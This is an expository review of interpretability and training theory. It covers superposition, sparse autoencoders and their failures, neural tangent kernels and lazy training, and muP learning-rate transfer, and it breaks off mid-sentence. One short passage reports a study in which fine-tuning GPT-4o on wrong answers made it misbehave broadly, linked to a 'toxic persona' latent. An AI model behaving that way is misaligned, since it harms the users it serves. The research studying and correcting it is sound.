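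Toy models of *computation* in superposition, where a network has to calculate new features and not just store old ones, are also easy to misread. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 units that seemed to compute a simple function of 100 features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Later experiments showed that the task itself mixed the features slightly, and when researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Another team then changed the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error, and the network did learn to share its units, using 5 to 7 for each feature. Even in this tiny network, whether superposition supports computation depends on the training objective.

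### Evidence from large models

The output layer of a language model provides the most direct evidence. It has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, in a space with a few thousand dimensions. Many of these directions have to overlap, but the model still distinguishes the tokens.

Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) used this to derive a scaling law from superposition. Their argument, as Shi and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

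1. If a layer of width m spreads many directions roughly evenly, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m.
2. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap.
3. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss.

They fitted the relation to openly released language models and found that the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width removes 47% of this part of the loss instead of the predicted 50%. The prediction fails in the toy model when feature frequencies fall off too steeply, but the token frequencies they measured were within the range where it should hold. Guo and colleagues also obtained a loss proportional to 1/m, but only above their critical width.

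The numerical match between the toy model and real models is unusually good, but it is less convincing as evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer, while the loss depends on the whole network. Other mechanisms might also produce an exponent close to 1. An experiment could test the proposed cause by changing the overlap between directions at a fixed width and checking whether the loss changes as predicted.

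Superposition may also help explain *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. In the toy model, vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, because a small change can activate many overlapping features at once. Shi and colleagues review a test on small synthetic classifiers in which all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. For image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the evidence is only correlational. It is unclear how much of the problem superposition explains in ordinary networks.

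Nobody has a full list of the features in the middle layers, so we can't compare their number with the layer width, and the argument for superposition there has to be indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. A model that responds to so many rare things with only a few thousand dimensions per layer meets the conditions under which features share dimensions in the toy model. Together with the evidence from the output layer, this makes superposition in large models very likely, although nobody has measured its extent in the middle layers.

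### From superposition to a method

If an activation h is a sum of a few directions from a long list, statisticians call the problem of finding that list, or dictionary, *dictionary learning* or *sparse coding*. Compressed sensing, a related area of mathematics, shows that when the dictionary is known and suitable, searching for the sparsest explanation of h can recover which features are active.

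Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work out an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Recovering the features by sparse search takes about 920 dimensions, while a single linear map that reads every feature needs about 20,000. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors. A typical language model has a width of about 4,096, which is enough for the first method but too small for the second.

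The difference appears even with two features stored in opposite directions on a line, so that h = x(1) − x(2). If each feature is either 0 or 1 and both are rare, a positive h nearly always means the first is active, and a negative h nearly always means the second is. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. But Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder can never explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so a feature can be present and usable even if a linear readout of it works poorly.

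Solving a search problem for every token is slow. An SAE replaces the search with a small trained network, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write in essentially this form:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here h is an activation taken from the language model, and a is a much longer list of numbers called *latents*. The function σ is a ReLU or a variant of it. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the learned dictionary, so ĥ reconstructs h as a sum of directions weighted by the latents. The original type of SAE minimizes

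‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |a(i)|

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second pushes most latents to zero, and a larger λ makes the result sparser. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents. The average number of active latents per token is called *L0*.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumptions that each feature corresponds to a single direction within one layer and that few features are active at a time. They also rely on a more doubtful assumption, that the dictionary giving the best sparse reconstruction is the one the model uses. The 2022 toy model showed that a network can store features in overlapping directions, but not that an autoencoder trained on the network's activations would find those directions. Shi and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse.

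Elhage and colleagues anticipated some of the difficulties. They noted that researchers would not know how many features to look for, and that a large language model might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

### From one layer to GPT-4

The scaling problem proved manageable. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 units, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Human raters found the latents far easier to interpret than the units.

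Eight months later, Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, training SAEs with up to 34 million latents on its middle layer (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Many latents responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Raising a latent's activation could also change the model's behaviour in a way that fitted the latent's apparent meaning. For instance, raising the Golden Gate Bridge latent made the model bring up the bridge constantly.

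In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Even an SAE this large therefore left out much of what GPT-4 used.

These projects showed that SAEs can find many meaningful directions in models near frontier scale, but most of the evidence came from examining latents and judging whether they made sense. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) praise the route from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool, but note that as an SAE's dictionary grows, one latent for "scientist" splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and others. The method doesn't determine which level of detail the model itself uses.

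### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, researchers began asking whether SAEs perform useful tasks better than methods that need less compute. They usually compare SAEs with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the raw activations that is fitted to labelled examples to detect some property.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They tested conditions where a dictionary of meaningful concepts should help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes won on some datasets. But the team gained no consistent advantage from adding them to a set of ordinary methods and picking the best method for each dataset.

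Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, but probes on SAE latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds of requests. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

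Neither result shows that the latents are meaningless. A linear probe has an advantage because it is trained on labels for the exact property being tested, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. SAEs may be more useful for discovering unexpected features than for detecting known ones. But if an SAE had isolated the model's representation of "harmful intent", a probe on the latents should have generalized at least as well as one on raw activations.

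Other experiments cast doubt on how interpretability is measured. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. A common automatic test has a language model describe each latent and then predict where it will be active. SAEs from the random models scored about as well on this test as SAEs from trained models. Text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it, so a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned.

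Shi and colleagues report a related 2026 experiment in which researchers kept the directions of SAEs close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so high scores on those evaluations are poor evidence that training has found the right directions.

### How training leads to wrong dictionaries

Researchers can check a dictionary directly only if they know the true features, so two teams went back to toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined the choice of L0, which most researchers had treated as a matter of preference. They built artificial activations from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

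With 11 active latents, the SAE learned the true features. With 5, it mixed correlated features together in every latent. With 18, it also learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct. The low setting made the wrong features reconstruct the data better than the true ones, beyond any effect it had on training difficulty. An SAE built with the true features and limited to 5 active latents had a reconstruction error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features.

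An SAE with too few active latents has to leave some features out. If two features often occur together, the SAE can reduce its average error by adding a little of one to the latent for the other. If they rarely occur together, it can do so by subtracting a little instead. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

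The features in this experiment were all at right angles, with more dimensions than features, so the SAE failed even without superposition. The result also undermines the common practice of favouring the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0, because a wrong dictionary can have lower error than a perfect one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. In Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, sparse probes also performed best at this L0. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Some of the poor results from 2025 may therefore reflect bad settings rather than a limit of the method.

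Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked whether the fault lies in the encoder, the part of an SAE that decides which latents are active. They tested SAEs on artificial data with new combinations of familiar features, and then replaced one part at a time:

- With the true dictionary and a separate sparse search for each input, recovery was nearly perfect at every size they tested.
- With the SAE's dictionary and the same search, the results remained poor.
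- A classical method of dictionary learning found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many.

So the main problem is that the learned dictionary's directions are substantially wrong, and a better search cannot compensate. The experiment also supports the idea behind SAEs, since it shows that sparse recovery works if the dictionary is right.

The same team's tests on real models gave some support for a change of method. A learned dictionary with a separate search for each input beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, their method was the only unsupervised one to beat probes on raw activations. This is one of the few cases in which a sparse dictionary has beaten that simple baseline, but it comes from the smallest Pythia model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite work on medical question answering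 and pathology in which SAEs trained for one field gave more stable features than general-purpose ones.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not be single directions. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and a natural way to represent a cycle is a ring, which needs two dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show such rings for days and months in the language model Mistral-7B. When they moved an activation around a ring, the model's predictions of day or month names changed accordingly, which shows that the model uses the ring. They also found a curve for age, along which the model shifted from "child" towards "senior".

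An ordinary SAE breaks a ring into pieces. If only one latent can be active for each point on the ring, every latent covers a short arc, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of latents required. For a feature with d dimensions and k active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this number grows at least in proportion to

(1/error)^((d − k)/k)

when k is smaller than d. With k equal to d, d latents are enough to represent the feature exactly.

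Even then, the original sparsity penalty encourages extra latents. Consider a point halfway between two latents at right angles. Representing it with those two latents requires each to be about 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. A new latent pointing straight at it would have a penalty of only 1. Adding latents can therefore lower the penalty even when they correspond to no separate feature. This argument applies to penalties on the sum of the latents. Dalili and Mahdavi do not claim it for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active.

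One proposed SAE activates small groups of directions together. For month names in Mistral-7B, the selection procedure picked out 77 latents from an ordinary SAE but only 8 groups from the new one, and one group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. Each group has several dimensions, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The new SAE also reduced *absorption*, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover, but it reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately.

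Features that form rings and curves are compatible with superposition, because planes can overlap in a crowded space just as single directions can, but they contradict the assumption that each latent corresponds to one feature. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established how common multi-dimensional features are, so it is hard to say how much they contribute to the problems with SAEs.

### What laboratories use SAEs for

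Laboratories continued to use SAEs after the negative results, mostly to generate hypotheses. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in a narrow field made it misbehave in general. They compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found one associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

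In the same year, Anthropic's researchers traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas and could change the answer by replacing it. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

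In both cases the convincing evidence came from the intervention. A researcher can test a candidate latent by changing it and observing the model, even if the dictionary is incomplete or partly wrong. This is enough for many investigations, but Elhage and colleagues had the more ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features to rule out hidden ones, which requires a complete and correct dictionary. Gao and colleagues' reconstruction losses show that even very large dictionaries are incomplete, and the toy experiments show that a dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still be incorrect.

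## The lazy regime of infinitely wide networks

In the limit of infinite width, a network with the usual random starting weights fits its training data even though its weights barely change. This is the *lazy regime*. A similarity measure called the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, governs training in this regime.

For a few years, many researchers hoped that the NTK would explain deep learning in general. The theorems still hold, but the image networks that work best learn their features during training, which a lazy network cannot do. The lazy regime may better describe fine-tuning, where a language model starts with features it has already learned.

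### How the output can change while the weights stay put

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a(i) σ(w(i)·x)

Here w(i) and a(i) are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i, and σ is its nonlinear function. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a typical size of 1. The m terms partly cancel, so their sum is about √m in size. Dividing by √m keeps the size of the initial output near 1 at any width.

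Ignoring constants, training then works as follows:

1. The gradient of the output with respect to any one weight contains the factor 1/√m, so training moves each weight by about 1/√m.
2. The effect of this movement on the output is the movement times the gradient, or about 1/m.
3. Gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that reduce the error, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With m units, the output changes by about m × 1/m = 1.
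4. The gradients also change slightly as the weights move. This adds a correction of about (1/√m)³ per unit, or at most 1/√m in total.

With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, the output changes by about 1, and the correction is at most about 0.01. At infinite width the correction vanishes, and the network equals its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

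This model is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x.

### Training as kernel regression

When gradient descent corrects an error on one training example, the network's outputs for other inputs change too. The NTK measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

For the network above, this is an average over the hidden units:

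K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ [σ(w(i)·x) σ(w(i)·x′) + a(i)² σ′(w(i)·x) σ′(w(i)·x′) (x·x′)]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. As m grows, the average settles to a fixed value that no longer depends on the particular random weights. Because the weights barely move, K also stays constant during training. In a real network, researchers can compute K from the current weights at any moment. They call this the *empirical* NTK, and it can change.

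With squared loss and very small steps, the output for any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = − Σ K(x, x(j)) · (f(x(j)) − y(j))

The sum runs over the training examples x(j) with targets y(j). Each example pulls on the output for x in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to x. If K is constant and the initial output is zero, training ends at

f(x) = Σ c(j) K(x, x(j))

where the numbers c(j) make the formula fit every training example exactly. This is *kernel regression*, a method much older than deep learning. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a fully trained network of large but finite width makes almost the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. The width their proof requires grows with the number of training examples.

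### Why it looked like a theory of deep learning

The NTK explained how gradient descent can bring the training loss of an infinitely wide network to zero. This was a long-standing puzzle because the loss is a complicated function of the weights, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) lists this risk among the reasons why deep learning "should not work". In the lazy regime, the training errors split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel on the training data. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt) over training time t, so the training loss goes to zero if all eigenvalues are positive.

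The same eigenvalues determine which patterns the network learns from little data and which need more. Simon and colleagues cite several groups that used these eigenvalues to accurately predict the average test error of linearized networks for any target function. The kernel also depends on the architecture, so it shows which kinds of function an architecture favours.

There was also good reason to expect the infinite-width limit to describe practice, since networks with millions of parameters did well on datasets of 50,000 examples, and wider ones usually did better. Early experiments gave mixed results. According to *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), one team found that a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 agreed well with its linear approximation until late in training, while another found large gaps for two other standard image networks.

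### Scale decides the regime

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that laziness is not specific to wide networks. They multiplied a model's output by a constant α. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the targets, so the gradients barely change. They proved that almost any smooth model with an initial output of zero follows its linear approximation when α is large.

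Simon and colleagues reproduce a version of their main illustration. A *teacher* network with three hidden units labels two-dimensional inputs, and a *student* with 200 units learns to match it:

f(x) = (α/200) Σ a(i) ReLU(w(i)·x)

At this width, the 1/√m scaling used above corresponds to α = √200 ≈ 14. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and turned towards the teacher's three directions, so the student discovered the features behind the labels. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The first case is the *feature-learning* regime, also called rich. (Kumar and colleagues later proposed that grokking is a delayed switch from the lazy regime to this one.)

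A network can fit its training data in the lazy regime and still generalize badly. Chizat and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training examples and 50 student units. As they enlarged the student's initial weights, which made it lazier, its test loss rose and then levelled off at the linear approximation's test loss.

Lazy training is sometimes better, though. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) trained networks across a wide range of widths and values of α. On real image data, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features. The α at which a network became lazy fell as 1/√width, so widening a network can make it lazy if α is fixed close to the boundary.

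### Networks against their own kernels

Arora and colleagues found a way to compute the exact kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks, which let them measure how well such networks would classify CIFAR-10. They compared these kernels with ordinary networks of 1,024 channels per layer and used no aids such as data augmentation. Some of the networks used *global average pooling*, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layer.

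| Layers | Network, with pooling | Kernel, with pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.8% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 75.9% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 76.7% | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| 11 | 82.9% | 77.4% | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| 21 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.1% |

Arora and colleagues reported a gap of 5 to 6 percentage points. That figure holds for most of the networks with pooling, but the kernels were more accurate in several shallower cases, and the deepest network without pooling outperformed its kernel by more than 11 points. The best kernel was about 10 points better than any earlier fixed kernel on this dataset. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) describes a later kernel that reached 89%, matching the 2012 network AlexNet, although this kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer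 learns.

Chizat and colleagues reported much larger gaps for widened versions of standard networks. VGG-11 scored 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearized, and a ResNet scored 91.0% and 56.7%. However, the linearized models classified only 55–61% of their *training* images correctly. Much of each gap therefore reflects slow, poorly conditioned training, so Arora and colleagues' comparison is the fairer test of what a fixed kernel can do.

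A gap of a few points could still mean that the kernel captures most of what a network does. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, looked instead at how fast the test error falls as training data grows. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic generated images, and fitted the error to n^(−β), where n is the number of examples:

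| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at the start of training | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

With exponents this different, the kernel falls further behind as the dataset grows. The network kept its advantage at a quarter of the original width and at 16 times that width. This is consistent with the theorems, which require the width to be much larger than the number of training examples. In practice, the width is usually much smaller.

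### How far the kernel moves

A lazy network's empirical kernel stays nearly constant during training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs and then more slowly for the rest of training, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

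To test whether these changes were useful, they trained the network normally for a while, then switched to its linear approximation and finished training with that. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearizing at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as normal training throughout. Early in training, the full network also beat its linear approximation at very low learning rates, so large steps cannot be the only reason that real networks leave the lazy regime.

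Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel's improvement slows down. They plotted the error of a classifier built from the current kernel against training time on log-log axes. After about half an epoch of nearly lazy training, the error fell along a straight line until the network had almost fitted its data. They consider their measurements compatible with Fort and colleagues', so the disagreement is largely about which scale to use. More recently, *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reported that a vision transformer's kernel settled within 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run, but the paper tracked the kernel on only ten training examples.

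Another of Vyas and colleagues' results may be more relevant to language-model pretraining, which rarely repeats data. They took kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images, and used each kernel to learn from 500 examples. The more images a network had trained on, the better its kernel performed, so the features were still improving at the largest dataset they tried.

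### Are missing features really to blame?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that researchers are too quick to blame the poor performance of kernels on their lack of feature learning. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every feature it could learn, so the final layer only has to select the useful ones. On this view, kernels do poorly partly because they correspond to training with plain gradient descent, while practitioners use better optimizers such as Adam.

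Sernau tested this on a six-layer transformer trained on web text, replacing its MLP layers with different versions. A standard NTK layer did worse than an MLP layer whose features were frozen at their random starting values. Neither could learn features, so the gap must have had another cause. A new kernel that imitates a variant of the Adam optimizer closely matched the frozen MLP layer.

This is good evidence that the optimizer explains part of the gap, but the new kernel matched only the frozen layer, and Sernau left the comparison with a fully trained one at very large widths to future work. The theoretical argument also covers what the final layer could select, but not how many examples it would need. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks that learn features can need less data than kernels when the target depends on only a few directions in the input. When Vyas and colleagues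 trained their network and both kernels with the same optimizer, the network still made better use of extra data.

Another objection is that lazy networks do learn features. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained very wide networks on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. At a width of 10,000, the largest average change in any unit across inputs was about 0.10, but the layer's total shift (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 4.90. At a width of 30,000, the two figures were 0.14 and 10.56. They conclude that the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes is too simple.

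The standard theory predicts that the total shift does not vanish, because m changes of about 1/√m each have a combined Euclidean norm of about 1. That shift still becomes negligible relative to the activations of the whole layer, whose norm grows as √m. The theory also predicts that single units move less as the network widens, but in this experiment they moved more. The networks may therefore not have been in the lazy regime, which would make them weak evidence about that regime.

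### Fine-tuning is closer to linear

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already produce useful features, so small changes may be enough to learn a new task. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2022) extended the NTK to Adam and to pretrained models, and found that fine-tuning can behave like kernel regression when a prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining. The experiments covered only few-shot classification with one masked language model, and some tasks did not show kernel behaviour.

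Two other papers support a looser version of this claim. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a large language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but mainly in size, while its direction stays stable. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already has. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can keep fine-tuning close to linear.

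Simon and colleagues also cite Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025) as evidence for near-linear fine-tuning. According to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), Ren and Sutherland used the empirical kernel to analyse fine-tuning, including training on pairs of better and worse answers. An empirical kernel can be useful even if it changes during training, so using one does not by itself show that a model is lazy. Near-linear fine-tuning also does not explain how the model acquired its features, since that happened in pretraining.

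### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The original limit excludes feature learning because it scales the output by 1/√m. If the output is instead an average over the hidden units, with the factor 1/m, the random initial contributions almost cancel and the output starts near zero. To bring the output to about 1, each unit's contribution has to change by about 1, regardless of the width. The hidden features therefore keep changing even in the limit, provided the learning rate grows with the width.

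Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors on their teacher-student task. With 1/√m, the student generalized poorly as its width grew, while with 1/m its test loss stayed close to zero. Vyas and colleagues saw the first pattern on image data. With a fixed number of training examples, their networks improved with width up to a point, then got worse and approached the error of the infinite-width kernel.

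The NTK theorems hold for the scaling they assume, under which a sufficiently wide network becomes a kernel method. It was a mistake to treat this as the only infinite-width limit and to assume that successful networks were close to it. The maximal update parametrization (muP) extends the feature-learning limit to deep networks.

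## Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The maximal update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates to a network's width, so that features change equally fast at every width. The rules come from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Developers mainly use them to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a model more than a hundred times larger, which would be far too expensive to tune by trial.

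Learning rates do carry over this way in language models with billions of parameters. But the theoretical explanation relies on an assumption that holds only early in training. After that, weight decay seems to be responsible for much of the transfer.

### Why a small model's learning rate fails

In standard practice, wider networks start with smaller weights, which keeps their initial outputs at the same size, but all layers share one learning rate. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers this way on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest one or made its training diverge.

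As a network widens, different layers need different corrections to their learning rates, so lowering one shared rate is not enough. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for plain gradient descent. Under common assumptions, the rate for hidden layers should fall as 1/√n with width n, and the rate for the output layer as 1/n. With one shared rate, either the outputs grow without bound as the network widens or the hidden layers almost stop learning. The problem may not appear until a model passes a certain size, so small experiments can fail to reveal it.

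Yang and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a sum of n independent random numbers with mean zero. The sum's typical size grows as √n, so the best factor c to multiply it by depends on n. If c is written as α/√n, the best α is nearly the same for every large n, and an experiment with a moderate n can find it with little compute. muP similarly rewrites the learning rate of each layer.

### The rule for a hidden layer

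Take one unit in a hidden layer, with C inputs of about size 1:

y = Σ w(i) x(i)

Under Adam, the rule follows in four steps:

1. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√C, so the terms partly cancel and y is about 1.
2. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, however large the gradient is.
3. For a single training example, the gradient for w(i) is x(i) times a number that all the unit's weights share. The changes Δw(i)x(i) therefore all have the same sign, and y changes by about Cη.
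4. If the width grows from C to mC, dividing η by m keeps the change in y the same.

Step 3 assumes *alignment*, meaning that updates point in the same direction as the inputs. If updates and inputs were unrelated, the changes would partly cancel and add up to only √C × η, and the right correction would be √m.

The full recipe for Adam treats the input, hidden and output layers differently. When the width is multiplied by m, the settings change as follows:

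| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (input) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ m | ÷ m | unchanged | ÷ m |
| Output | ÷ m | ÷ m² | unchanged | ÷ m |

The embedding keeps its learning rate because it only looks up a list of numbers for each token, with no sum that grows with width. In attention, muP divides the dot product of a query and a key by their length d, rather than by √d as standard transformers do, because queries and keys become correlated during training.

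*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Yang and Littwin (2023) with extending the theory to Adam and showing that muP is the only infinite-width limit with maximal updates in this sense. These results do not fully explain why transfer is useful. The best learning rate has to settle at a width where the loss is still improving with width, because nobody would need a large model that behaved exactly like a small one. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle.

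*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) cites Hayou's proof that the best learning rate converges under muP, and adds that for transfer to work, it must also converge quickly enough compared with the loss. Hayou's proof covers deep linear networks trained on all their data at every step, a much simpler case than a transformer.

### From small proxies to GPT-3

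The most carefully controlled test in the 2022 paper used a translation model with 40 million parameters. With equal compute, Yang and colleagues could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 when they searched on the narrow copy and 35.00 when they searched on the full model, and the scores from the narrow-copy searches varied less. When they copied settings from the narrow model without muP, training diverged.

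The search for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, covered 256 settings on a proxy model with about 13 million parameters. It used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. The resulting settings gave BERT-large a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. The search also supplied settings for the smaller BERT-base.

Their largest test was on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They reduced the width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy with about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% of the pretraining compute. The resulting full-size model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. On the team's benchmarks, it was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

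This experiment shows that settings from a tiny proxy can work well at 6.7 billion parameters, but not how much of the improvement came from muP, because the two models differed in several ways. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the muP model used higher numerical precision because its training had kept diverging. Everett and colleagues add that the muP model had separate learning rates for different layers and several tuned constants, while the baseline had one global learning rate.

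Several developers have since adopted such rules. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere models among those whose published recipes use a variant of muP. For Llama 4, Meta developed a technique called MetaP to set each layer's learning rate and initialization scale. Meta reports that MetaP makes settings transfer better across width, depth, batch size and training length, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Kosson and colleagues think MetaP is probably similar to muP, and note that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest it used muP too. Outsiders can't check how much the rules helped these commercial models.

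### The alignment does not last

Kosson and colleagues tested the derivation by measuring changes as fractions of the current weights and outputs:

(relative change in output) = r × (relative change in weights)

The *alignment ratio* r is the updates' alignment with the inputs divided by the existing weights' alignment with them. At the start of training, the random weights have an alignment of only about 1/√C, so r is about √C if the updates align perfectly. To keep the change in output constant when the width grows by a factor of m, the relative change in the weights then has to shrink by a factor of √m. Dividing Adam's learning rate by m has exactly this effect at the start of training.

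In Llama-style networks of different widths, including one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the alignment ratio depended on width at first, as muP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the relative weight changes should be the same size at every width, so shrinking them in wide networks is a mistake.

Large batches are one reason. Step 3 of the derivation considered a single example, but a real update sums the gradients from a batch of B tokens. For any one token, the contributions of the other tokens are each weaker by a factor of √C, because they are not aligned with it. If they are independent, their sum grows as √B, so they dominate when B is much larger than C. In these experiments B was 1,048,576, so at a width C of 2,048, the other tokens would together have about √512 ≈ 23 times the effect of the token's own gradient. Early in training,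 the gradients of different tokens are strongly correlated, so the derivation's assumption holds for a while.

The weights also change, and after enough steps they consist mostly of accumulated updates rather than their random starting values. The weights and the newest update then line up with the inputs about equally well, which gives a ratio near 1.

Everett and colleagues had already measured signs of this. On a scale where 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment, alignment in the MLP layers of their Adam-trained models never exceeded 0.8.

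### How weight decay takes over

AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the strength of the decay. The updates make the weights grow and the decay shrinks them. The two effects balance when the size of the weights is proportional to √(η/λ). Since each update is proportional to η, the relative update at this equilibrium is proportional to

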